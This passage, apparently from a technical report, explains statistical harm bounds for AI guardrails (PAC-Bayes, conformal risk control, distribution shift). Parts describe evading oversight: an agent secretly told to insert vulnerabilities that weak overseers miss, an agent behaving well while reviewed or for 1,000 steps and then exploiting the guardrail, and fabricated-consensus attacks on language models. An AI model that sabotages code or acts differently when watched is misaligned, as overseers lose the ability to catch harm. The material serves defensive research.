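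The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under $Q$ of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over guardrails $h$. It measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$ and is zero if they are the same. If the company starts with 148 equally weighted guardrails and puts all of $Q$'s weight on one, the divergence is $\ln 148$, or 5.0. If it spreads $Q$ evenly over ten of them, the divergence is 2.7.

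The left side is the same divergence for two yes-or-no probabilities, $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q) = p\,(\ln p - \ln q) + (1-p)\big(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\big)$. It grows as $q$ moves away from $p$, so a limit on it also limits how far the true risk can exceed the measured risk. When the measured risk is zero, the divergence equals $-\ln(1-q)$, which is almost exactly $q$ for small $q$.

McAllester's older form of the bound, proved in the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), is easier to read but much looser for small risks. It limits the gap between true and measured risk to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2n/\delta))/2n}$.

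### The price of choosing

Suppose the 148 candidates are wordings of the instruction for a language-model guardrail. The company runs them all on its 10,000 reviewed actions and picks one that approved none of the harmful actions. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the theorem is (5.0 + 8.3)/10,000, so the harm bound is 0.0013. The table compares this bound with other 95% bounds that the company could compute when the guardrail approved no harmful action.

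| How the company uses its 10,000 actions | Bound |
|---|---|
| Fixes one guardrail in advance and tests it on all of them | 0.0003 |
| Chooses on 5,000 and tests the winner on the other 5,000 | 0.0006 |
| Chooses one of 148 and divides the 5% chance of error equally among them | 0.0008 |
| Chooses one of 148 and uses Maurer's theorem | 0.0013 |
| Chooses one of 148 and uses McAllester's square-root form | 0.030 |

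The first row is the exact binomial bound. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, compares the two kinds of bound, and for a predictor fixed in advance the right-hand side is $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. Choosing a candidate with the same data therefore loosens the company's bound by 0.001. About half of this comes from the divergence of 5.0, which is the penalty for singling out one candidate. The rest comes from $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, or 5.3, which appears because the proof covers all mixtures of guardrails at once. Maurer roughly halved this term from the $\ln(2n)$ in an earlier version of the bound, and wrote that he didn't know whether it could be removed. A company that will only deploy a single candidate can avoid this term by using the bound in the third row.

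For 10,000 actions and a clean record, Maurer's theorem gives a bound of 0.0008 even when the divergence between posterior and prior is zero. Holding out half of the log gives a tighter bound whatever the prior, so PAC-Bayes is worth using here only if a guardrail trained on half the actions would be noticeably worse.

### Why every posterior is covered at once

The proof starts with a single guardrail $h$, chosen without reference to the data. Its measured risk is unlikely to be far from its true risk, and Maurer expresses this as a bound on an exponential moment:

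$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\right] \le 2\sqrt n.$$

The exponential is huge when measured and true risk are far apart, so this bound limits how often they can be far apart, whatever the true risk is. Because the company fixed $P$ before seeing the data, the same bound holds for the average of these exponentials over all guardrails, weighted by $P$. By Markov's inequality, that average is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

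$Q$ comes in only now, through a change-of-measure inequality that Donsker and Varadhan proved in general form. For any function $g$ of the guardrail,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[g(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{g(h)}\big].$$

If $Q$ favours guardrails for which $g$ is exceptionally large (the luckiest ones) and $P$ gave them little weight, the divergence is large enough to offset those values of $g$. Setting $g(h)$ to $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))$ and using the convexity of kl gives the theorem. The only random event in the argument concerns the average under $P$, which does not depend on $Q$, so the company can inspect the data as much as it likes before choosing $Q$.

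*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) uses the same steps to prove a more general theorem that allows measures of the gap other than kl. Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step in his proof.

### A wrong prior and a wrong belief

The proof does not require $P$ to be a good guess. Suppose the company's final guardrail had a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$. The divergence is then 693 and the bound is 0.068, about 50 times higher than before. With a weight of $2^{-100{,}000}$ the bound is 0.999, and with a weight of zero the divergence is infinite and the bound is 1. All of these bounds are valid, but a worse prior makes them looser, and the last is vacuous, meaning that it is no lower than the largest possible value.

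A wrong prior can make a Bayesian bound much too low. Suppose a colleague is as confident in the agent as if she had already seen a million harmless actions (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1,000,000). After she observes 10,000 more actions without harm, her 95% credible bound on the harm rate is 0.000003. If the true rate is 0.0002, the agent still has about a 14% chance of producing that clean record, and her bound would then be nearly 70 times too low.

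Her prior is a set of beliefs about how often the agent does harm, and her conclusion is only as good as those beliefs. The prior in PAC-Bayes is closer to a way of dividing the 5% chance of error among the candidates, as in the third row of the table, where each of the 148 gets an equal share. A Bayesian harm bound needs realisability, whereas Maurer's theorem holds even if every candidate guardrail is terrible. But the company must assume that its actions are independent draws from one distribution, and the 95% confidence applies to the procedure, not to the particular guardrail.

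The one kind of wrong prior that breaks the guarantee is one chosen after looking at the data. Suppose there are a million candidates, all with a true risk of 0.001. By luck, about 45 of them will approve no harmful action in 10,000. If the company then claims it had put all its prior weight on one of the 45, it gets a divergence of zero and a bound of 0.0008, which is below the true risk. Equal weights on all million candidates give a divergence of 13.8 and a valid bound of 0.0022.

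So a better prior gives a more useful bound. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) notes that strong guarantees need priors with enough weight on predictors that perform well. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes the same point about written instructions, where there are so many possible texts that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous. For an instruction of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, a prior that gives all such texts equal probability has a divergence of 230, and with 500 reviewed cases and no errors the bound is 0.38. If the prior were a language model that gave each token of the final instruction a probability of one in ten, the divergence would be 46 and the bound 0.10.

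### The Gibbs posterior

The theorem is valid for every $Q$, so it is natural to ask which $Q$ has the lowest bound. For a closely related bound by Olivier Catoni, with the trade-off between fit and divergence fixed in advance, the answer is the $Q$ that minimises $n\hat R(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. The solution is the Gibbs posterior,

$$Q^*(h) \propto P(h)\,e^{-n\hat R(h)}.$$

Here $n\hat R(h)$ is the number of harmful actions that guardrail $h$ approved, so each one multiplies the guardrail's weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Bayes' rule also multiplies a prior weight by a factor that is larger for candidates that fit the data better. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) show in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that the two rules coincide when the candidates are probabilistic models and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the observed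 outcome. The factor $e^{-n\hat R(h)}$ is then the likelihood, and the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. Minimising the bound also amounts to maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior and the models together assigned to the data. Bayesian statisticians use this quantity to compare models.

This gives the Bayesian posterior a limited frequentist justification. The bound covers the average logarithmic loss on new cases from the same distribution, so it doesn't certify that a posterior probability of harm is correct. Logarithmic loss also has no upper limit, because a model that gives probability zero to an event that then happens has an infinite loss. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) also notes that log-likelihoods are rarely bounded, so the simplest theorems don't cover them.

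Germain and colleagues first avoid this problem by excluding any model whose loss can fall outside some range from $a$ to $b$. Even then, one of the bounds for which the exact Bayesian posterior is the best $Q$ contains the constant $\frac{1}{2}(b-a)^2$, which does not shrink with more data. If $b-a$ is 2 or more, this bound is vacuous for every sample size. A model's loss has that range if the model can be nearly certain of some outcomes and give others a probability below 0.135, which is not extreme. Replacing the factor $n$ by $\sqrt n$ makes the bound converge, but the best $Q$ is then a more cautious version of the Bayesian posterior that gives 10,000 cases roughly the weight of 100. Germain and colleagues also prove bounds for some unbounded losses, but these require assumptions about how the data arose.

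For a bounded loss, such as one that records whether a harmful action was approved, the Gibbs posterior avoids these problems. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015) emphasises that the guarantees then need no model of how the data were generated.

### One guardrail or a random one

If $Q$ is spread evenly over ten guardrails, the bound applies to a company that picks one of the ten at random for each new action. A company that picks once and keeps its choice has a weaker guarantee, because one of the ten could have up to ten times the average risk. The company could instead use a majority vote of the ten. Germain and colleagues note that such a vote errs at most twice as often as the random pick, so a bound of 0.0011 becomes 0.0022.

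Concentrating $Q$ on a single guardrail avoids the issue, but it fails for a neural network with continuous weights. A prior spread smoothly over all possible weights gives any exact setting zero probability, so the divergence is infinite. Rounding the weights to a finite set of values solves this.

The loss also needs an upper limit, as in conformal risk control. If no action can cost more than 10,000 dollars, a bound of 0.0013 on the rescaled loss means an expected loss of at most 13 dollars per proposed action. If the limit is a million dollars, the same bound allows an expected loss of up to 1,300 dollars.

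### From handwritten digits to guardrail models

For large networks, the main obstacle is the size of the divergence between the posterior and the prior. Suppose a network has a million 16-bit weights, and the prior gives every setting of them equal probability. A posterior that puts all its probability on one setting then has a divergence of about 11 million nats, which is too large for a data set of 50,000 cases to give a useful bound. Bounds of this kind were vacuous for neural networks for years.

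Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy changed this in 2017 with networks that sort handwritten digits into two classes. They searched for a broad region of weight settings that all performed well, so that $Q$ could spread over it and stay closer to the prior. Their bounds on the error rate were between about 16% and 22%, while the measured test error was about 3%. The bounds were loose, but older theory gave no useful bounds for these networks, which had many more weights than training images.

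Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues applied the same theory to robot control tasks such as avoiding obstacles and grasping objects. They treat each training environment as one case and the robot's cost in it as the loss, and the bound applies to new environments from the same distribution. Events within an environment may depend on each other in any way because each run counts as a single case, so a thousand runs give only a thousand cases.

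Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds on how well language models predict the next token. Their prior gives more weight to models that take fewer bits to describe, so each additional bit adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the divergence. A bound on next-token prediction is still far from a bound on harm.

Two papers from 2026 compress only the changes made in fine-tuning and treat the original model as part of the fixed prior. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models that learn by trial and error from answers a program can check. They first train a large teacher without limiting its complexity. They then train a student with very few adjustable numbers, as few as one, to imitate the teacher, and round those numbers. The theorem's complexity penalty depends only on the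 description of the final student, so the teacher's search doesn't loosen the bound. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy.

This is impressive for models with billions of weights, but their bound has the square-root form. With 10,000 training prompts and a 100-bit description, it subtracts about six percentage points from the measured accuracy. That margin is fine for accuracy but much too coarse for rare harms. Zhu and colleagues also exclude environments that change over time, such as live tool services, and many AI agents work in such settings.

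Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, come closest to the company's problem. They adapt existing guardrail models to new safety rules, and train and certify on the same labelled examples. In one configuration, adapting a 32-layer guardrail takes one two-bit number per layer, or 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so they use one shared scale, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. If such a guardrail approved no harmful action among the company's 10,000, their formula would give a bound of 0.7% with the shared scale and 4.1% with separate scales. The shared scale gave the tightest bounds in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss they tested, and the complexity of the adaptation mattered more than the size of the underlying model.

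The certificate assumes that the supervised AI system stays the same, including its weights, its system prompt and the mix of requests it receives. If a change alters the distribution these produce, the certificate must be recalculated. It also assumes that the original guardrail model is independent of the labelled examples. Public safety benchmarks could easily break that assumption, because the model may already have been trained on them.

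### Dependent actions and repeated checks

Maurer's version of the theorem requires independent actions and a sample size fixed in advance. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) relaxes both conditions with Ville's inequality. For each candidate, it defines a process that, like the stake in a betting game, does not grow in expectation. The average of these processes, weighted by $P$, does not grow in expectation either, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it never reaches $1/\delta$. The change-of-measure inequality then turns this into a bound that holds for all $Q$ at all times, so the company can update $Q$ after every action and stop when it likes.

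Chugg and colleagues still need independent actions for the kl form of the theorem. Letting the company choose when to stop loosens its bound moderately, from 0.0013 to 0.0023 at 10,000 actions.

Other bounds in the paper allow each action to depend on earlier ones. One of them requires the company to choose a tuning parameter between 0 and 1 in advance. If it chooses 0.9, the bound after 10,000 actions with no harmful approvals is 0.0009, and each harmful approval adds about 0.00026. The 0.0009 is lower than the 0.0013 for independent actions because choosing a parameter that suits a record with few harmful approvals avoids the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term.

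But for dependent actions, Chugg and colleagues bound the average risk over the steps so far, where each step's risk is conditional on everything before it. This average equals the risk of the next action if the actions are independent draws from one distribution, but otherwise it may not. For example, an agent that does no harm during 10,000 reviewed steps and starts to do harm when the reviewers leave has an average risk of zero over those steps. The bound on that average is correct, but it doesn't limit the later harm.

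### Tuning a conformal predictor on its own calibration set

PAC-Bayes can also help with conformal prediction, where a poor score gives prediction sets too large to be useful. Tuning the score on the calibration cases would break the rank argument, so earlier methods kept a separate batch for recalibration. Sharma, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-Bayes Generalization Certificates for Learned Inductive Conformal Prediction*, instead choose a distribution $Q$ over the score's parameters. The usual rank rule computes a threshold for each draw from $Q$ using the calibration set. PAC-Bayes bounds limit both the miscoverage and the size of the prediction sets for all $Q$, so the method can search for the $Q$ with the smallest sets that still meets the coverage target.

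In Sharma and colleagues' tests on regression and image classification, their method gave smaller prediction sets than a baseline calibrated on a held-out batch, especially when data were scarce. The baseline guarantees coverage with confidence $1-\delta$ by adding a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$ to the miscoverage rate, where $N$ is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a user who wants at most 10% miscoverage has to calibrate for 6.1%. Sharma and colleagues also describe an exact calculation that would let the same user calibrate for about 8.5%, so their method's advantage may come partly from the baseline's loose margin. A hybrid that uses some of the data to set the prior and the rest to optimise $Q$ and compute the guarantee gave their best results.

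## What happens when deployment differs from the calibration cases?

Conformal risk control and PAC-Bayes both assume that the next action comes from the same process as the reviewed ones. The company's agent will probably break this assumption within weeks, because its users, its tools and the model behind it all change. A difference between the process that produced the calibration cases and the one in deployment is called a distribution shift. A small shift weakens a harm bound slightly, and there is a formula for its maximum effect.

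### How much a shift can add to the risk

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same cases. Suppose the company calibrates a guardrail on actions from a distribution $P$ and deploys it on actions from $Q$. For any fixed threshold and any loss between 0 and 1,

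$$R_Q \le R_P + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q),$$

where $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the risks under the two distributions. For a yes-or-no loss this follows from the definition. "The guardrail approves a harmful action" is one event, so its probability can't change by more than the largest difference. For other losses, Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove the same inequality with the distance multiplied by the range of the loss. If an action can cost at most 10,000 dollars, a shift of 0.01 can add up to 100 dollars to the expected loss per action. The inequality holds for every calibration set, so it also holds on average, and a conformal guarantee of $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha$ plus the distance.

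A shift can raise the risk by nearly this much. Suppose the agent gains a database tool and uses it in one action in a thousand, every use is harmful, and the guardrail approves them all. The distance is 0.001, and the risk rises by almost exactly that much. For a company with a 1% target, the limit rises to 1.1%, which hardly matters. But a company that reviewed a million actions to support a bound of one in a million could have a true risk of 0.001, a thousand times its bound. So a tight bound needs a much stronger assumption about shift than a loose one.

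Most shifts weaken the guarantee less than the inequality allows, because only changes that affect the loss matter. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove their version of the inequality for the distribution of a model's errors, which can change far less than the distribution of the full data. For the company, only the guardrail's risk score and whether the action is harmful matter. If the agent starts writing its messages in Spanish, the text changes completely, but the bound still holds as long as the joint distribution of scores and harms stays the same.

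### Can the company rule out a small shift?

To keep its bound, the company needs evidence that the distance is small, but a limited number of actions can't reliably reveal a very small shift. If the company observes $n$ independent actions after the possible shift, the probability that any test detects a shift of size $d$ can exceed the test's false-alarm rate by at most $nd$, even if the test uses perfect knowledge of the old distribution. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, no test on 100 new actions has more than a 15% chance of detecting a shift of 0.001, and no test on 10,000 new actions has more than a 6% chance of detecting a shift of one in a million.

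Practical tests need more data than this. If one action in a thousand uses a new tool, the company needs about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A new tool is easy to recognise, and other shifts are harder to detect. If the share of messages going to outside addresses rises from 50% to 50.1%, detecting the change with 95% probability takes about 2.7 million actions. Ruling out a recognisable shift that affects one action in a million takes about three million. If reviewers labelled all of those actions, the company could bound the harm rate directly and would no longer need its old calibration set.

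Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators also developed a way to test exchangeability continuously, the conformal test martingale. It works like the betting game against the harm rate, but the company now bets against exchangeability:

1. Each new action gets a rank, the position of its risk score among all the scores so far. If the actions are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were.
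2. The company starts with a stake of 1. It might multiply the stake by 1.2 when a new score falls in the upper half of the ranking and by 0.8 when it falls in the lower half.
3. If the stake reaches 20, the company has good evidence against exchangeability, because by Ville's inequality this happens with a probability of at most 5% when the actions are exchangeable.

If an update to the agent puts 60% of new scores in the upper half, the stake reaches 20 after about 150 actions. If it puts only 50.1% there, reaching 20 takes about 1.5 million actions even with the best bet. The stake may never reach 20, because the new actions join the ranking and gradually come to look normal.

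Barber and colleagues note that such tests can detect changes or outliers but do not provide valid predictions once exchangeability has failed. A stake that stays low doesn't prove exchangeability either, because Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed shifts. The bet above uses only risk scores, so it can't detect a change in which actions with the same scores become more harmful. Even a very sensitive test of past actions can't show that the next action will be like them.

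The test can also reject exchangeability when the bound is still nearly right. Barber and colleagues point out that swapping two cases in a noisy time series may be undetectable even if a full reshuffle would be obvious. Their results require only that such swaps make little difference.

### Reweighting the old cases

If the company knows how the mix of actions has changed, it can correct for the change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this for shifts in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not. They weight each calibration case by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable its input is in deployment than it was in calibration. The new case also gets a weight, which depends on its own input. For conformal risk control, the weighted test is

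$$\frac{w_1 L_1(\lambda) + \dots + w_n L_n(\lambda) + w_{n+1} B}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + w_{n+1}} \le \alpha.$$

If the weights are right, the guarantee is as strong as before.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases. When the test cases were resampled to simulate a shift, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting the calibration cases by the true likelihood ratio brought it back to 90.8%. However, coverage varied more from split to split than without the shift, because weighted cases carry less information than the same number of unweighted ones.

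This loss can be large. Suppose three in a thousand of the company's logged actions are payments, and the agent then moves to the finance department, where 300 in a thousand are payments. The 30 payments in the log of 10,000 each get a weight of 100, and the other actions each get 0.7. The effective sample size, by the usual formula that Tibshirani and colleagues cite, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is about 330 here. A new payment also adds a weight of 100, about 1% of the new total of 10,100, so any target below about 1% blocks all payments. Before the move, the log could have supported a target of 0.01%.

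The method replaces exchangeability with two assumptions. The first is that the company knows the likelihood ratio, or can estimate it accurately from many unlabelled actions in the new setting, so it can't complete the correction before deployment unless it can predict the new mix. The second is that a payment with a given description is exactly as likely to be harmful as before, which is doubtful if the company has also updated the agent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with the corresponding method for label shift, where harmful actions would become more or less common but look the same as before. Neither method helps with a tool that the agent never used in the log, because there are no old cases to reweight.

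### Weights for a shift of unknown form

Barber and colleagues don't require the company to know the shift. It chooses fixed weights between 0 and 1, usually larger for recent cases, and the theorem states how much coverage a shift can cost. Farinhas and colleagues extended the result to conformal risk control. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss on the new case is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\sum_i w_i \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

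$Z$ is the whole sequence of calibration cases and the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap does not change the distribution of the sequence, so the added term is zero and the weights do not weaken the coverage guarantee. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

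On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues find that ordinary conformal prediction falls far below its 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stays close to it. But the added term is usually impossible to calculate, and they acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes it is small.

Down-weighting old cases also raises the smallest target the data can support, because it has much the same effect as having fewer cases. In one experiment, Farinhas and colleagues multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. All past cases together then count as at most 99 full-weight cases, so for a yes-or-no loss no target below 1% is attainable, no matter how long the record is.

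Even very slow drift rules out a tight bound. Suppose the distribution of the company's actions changes by at most one in a million from each action to the next, and the company uses only its last $m$ actions. The smallest attainable target is $1/(m+1)$, and the added term can be as large as $m$ in a million. When $m$ is 1,000, each is about 0.1%, so the limit is about 0.2%. No other window length or choice of fixed weights gives a lower limit.

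### Adjusting after each outcome

Another approach makes no assumption about the shift and corrects errors as they happen. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the error rate that they ask for after every case. If $\alpha$ is the long-run target, $\alpha_t$ is the rate in use at step $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, then

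$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

In the computing-bill example, a miss makes the next interval wider and a hit makes it slightly narrower. With a target of 10%, one miss cancels nine hits, so the miss rate settles at one in ten. This holds for any sequence of bills. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, and if it rises above one, the interval is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Its net change is $\gamma$ times the difference between the permitted and actual number of misses, so that difference is also limited. "Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" uses a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, which keeps the number of misses within 181 of 10% of the tasks. After 10,000 tasks, the miss rate is within 1.8 percentage points of 10%.

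Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the volatility of 12 shares. It stayed near 90% coverage on all 12, while an ordinary method with a fixed error rate failed badly on some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the intervals less stable, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the choice of step size. Gibbs and Candès contrast their approach with that of Cauchois and colleagues, who fix a limit on the shift in advance and calibrate for the worst distribution within that limit, much as one would with a credal set.

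As with the bound based on a die roll, correct coverage in the long run does not make the intervals informative.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update to decisions. A single number $\lambda$ sets how bold the system is, and it falls after a loss and rises slowly otherwise. The guarantee depends on the system being "eventually safe", meaning that if $\lambda$ stays below some level for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is acceptably low. The average loss over the first $t$ steps is then at most

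$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\mathrm{safe}})/\eta + K}{t},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target, $\eta$ the step size, $\lambda_1$ the starting value and $\lambda^{\mathrm{safe}}$ the safe level. In their simulations, a robot plans its path among recorded pedestrians. It avoided collisions when the step size was large enough and hit people when it was near zero.

A guardrail meets the condition easily, because a threshold of 0 blocks everything. Suppose the company starts with a threshold of 0.5, a step size of 0.05 and a target of 1%. Each approved harm lowers the threshold by 0.0495, and every other action raises it by 0.0005. After $t$ actions, the limit on the fraction that are approved harms is $0.01 + 11/t$, so the guardrail can approve at most 21 harmful actions among the first 1,000, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

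The same rule makes the method unsuitable for irreversible harm. After 1,000 actions without harm, the threshold reaches 1 and the guardrail approves everything. Dangerous scores are identified only after the guardrail approves a harmful action and the harm is observed. If that action wipes the company's backups, lowering the threshold afterwards does not restore them. An agent that understood the rule could behave well for 1,000 actions and then have any action approved. For a target of one in a million, the extra term takes 11 million actions to fall to that level.

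### Weak overseers and a stronger agent

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use conformal decision theory to supervise AI agents. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the agent proposes several actions, including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing, and rates how useful each one is. Several weaker models, the overseers, also score every action. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for the baseline. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda$ times the penalty, and $\lambda$ rises after a loss and falls otherwise. In this method a larger $\lambda$ is more cautious, and with a large enough $\lambda$ the system always chooses the baseline, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless.

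They tested it on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, one in 9 to 12 steps, one in 5 to 8, and one in 1 to 4. The shortest attempt was the baseline. On the longest attempt, the agent had a one-half probability of receiving a secret instruction to insert a security vulnerability. Ten calls to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, and each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

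| Target | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of vulnerable patches is close to every target, as the theorem predicts. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated solve rate of a system that ignores the overseers and chooses at random between the longest and shortest attempts, with odds that give the same share of vulnerable patches. The overseers improve on it by between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, or one to four issues out of 300, so they were not much use at telling good patches from sabotaged ones. At the 5% target, the company would have gained seven solved issues and deployed 15 vulnerable patches.

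In text-based games where players can gain by acting unethically, the method did better in this respect. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short run of 100 steps. In another software test, they raised the share of sabotaged attempts from 20% to 80% partway through, and the method stayed within about two percentage points of its target.

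The guarantee requires the overseers to score every risky action differently from the baseline. If they score a hidden vulnerability the same as the cautious patch, the penalty is zero and no value of $\lambda$ blocks the vulnerability. The guarantee also depends on knowing the loss. The researchers knew it immediately in the experiment because they had planted the vulnerabilities, but a real one might stay hidden for years. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of at most $D$ steps in observing the loss adds only $D/(t+1)$ to the bound, but they write that a method controlling a long-run rate is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

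### When the agent's new policy causes the shift

Much of the shift in the company's case comes from its own updates to the agent. This shift is easier to handle because the company may know exactly how it changed the agent's behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge, starting with a safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose risk is already at most $\alpha$ and a new policy trained to perform better. For a language model, the probability of each action can be computed under both policies, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio that the weighting method needs.

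The method caps this ratio at a number $\beta$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, each action's probability is the smaller of its probability under the new policy and $\beta$ times its probability under the safe one. Suppose the safe policy pays an invoice without asking 1% of the time, and the new policy does so 50% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, the probability of paying without asking is capped at 5%, while the probability of asking first stays at 50%. After rescaling, the deployed agent pays without asking about 9% of the time.

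The system uses rejection sampling because explicitly rescaling the probabilities would be impossible when the possible actions are all the texts a model could write. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability equal to the action's capped probability divided by its original probability, here 0.05/0.5 for paying and 1 for asking. If it rejects the action, it draws again.

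The method chooses $\beta$ by starting near zero, where the deployed policy is the safe one, and raising it step by step. At each step it estimates the risk by reweighting the safe policy's reviewed actions and assuming the worst about the new action, and it stops before the estimate passes $\alpha$. The theorem can't rely on monotone losses, as ordinary conformal risk control does, because $\beta$ changes which actions the agent takes, not how harmful each action is. It depends instead on stability, which is how much $\beta$ changes, relative to its size, when one calibration case replaces another. With a target of 1% and a maximum loss of 1, an average change of 0.1% raises the limit from 1% to about 1.1%. For a limit near one in a million, the average change must be about a millionth or less.

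Prinster and colleagues report three experiments:

- A language model answered medical questions, and a filter removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false, which can rise as the filter tightens. Their generalised version of conformal risk control kept this share at or below every target and kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and an adapted form of the original algorithm. This test used a threshold and no policy.
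- A model chose which records to learn from next in three data sets, and an artificial rule made some records off limits. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any control.
- A small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of biomolecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals came to break the design rules. Policy control kept the rate near the target, and targets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control because the model wasted fewer trials.

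These targets are far above any acceptable rate of serious harm. The exact weights also require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover.

The method assumes a stationary environment, in which only the policy changes and the same action in the same situation stays equally harmful. Prinster and colleagues write that a shift in the situations the agent meets may require recalibration. This could be a problem for the company's agent, which changes its environment when it edits files or when people reply to its messages. The cap also prevents the agent from taking any action that the safe policy never takes, which is sensible but limits what the agent can learn. The company must also begin with a policy that it knows to be safe at the chosen level. It can check this with a few hundred reviewed actions for a target of 1%, but for a target of one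 in a million, showing that the starting policy is safe is as hard as showing that the new policy is.

### Agents and users who look for errors

The shifts discussed so far have been accidents or side effects, but an agent or user who wants a harmful action approved will look for the guardrail's errors. This can invalidate the bound even if the guardrail stays the same. In the earlier calibration example, 50 of the 1,000 proposed actions were harmful, and the guardrail approved nine of them. The joint risk was 0.9% mainly because few of the proposed actions were harmful. If an attacker proposes only harmful actions, and these resemble the harmful ones in the calibration set, the risk rises to 18%. An attacker who gets ten attempts at wording an action, each with an independent 18% chance of approval, succeeds 86% of the time.

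Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated conformal prediction for four small open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell to 74% when they attacked the models by showing them the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

Average coverage can hide much of the damage from an attack. With the four models pooled, attacking only the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident cut coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, but cut overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%. The attacker didn't need to know the right answers. The study also tested a safety rule under which the system acts alone if only one answer remains in its prediction set and otherwise asks a person. Among the questions where the fake conversation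 changed the pooled answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer without asking in 12% of cases. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

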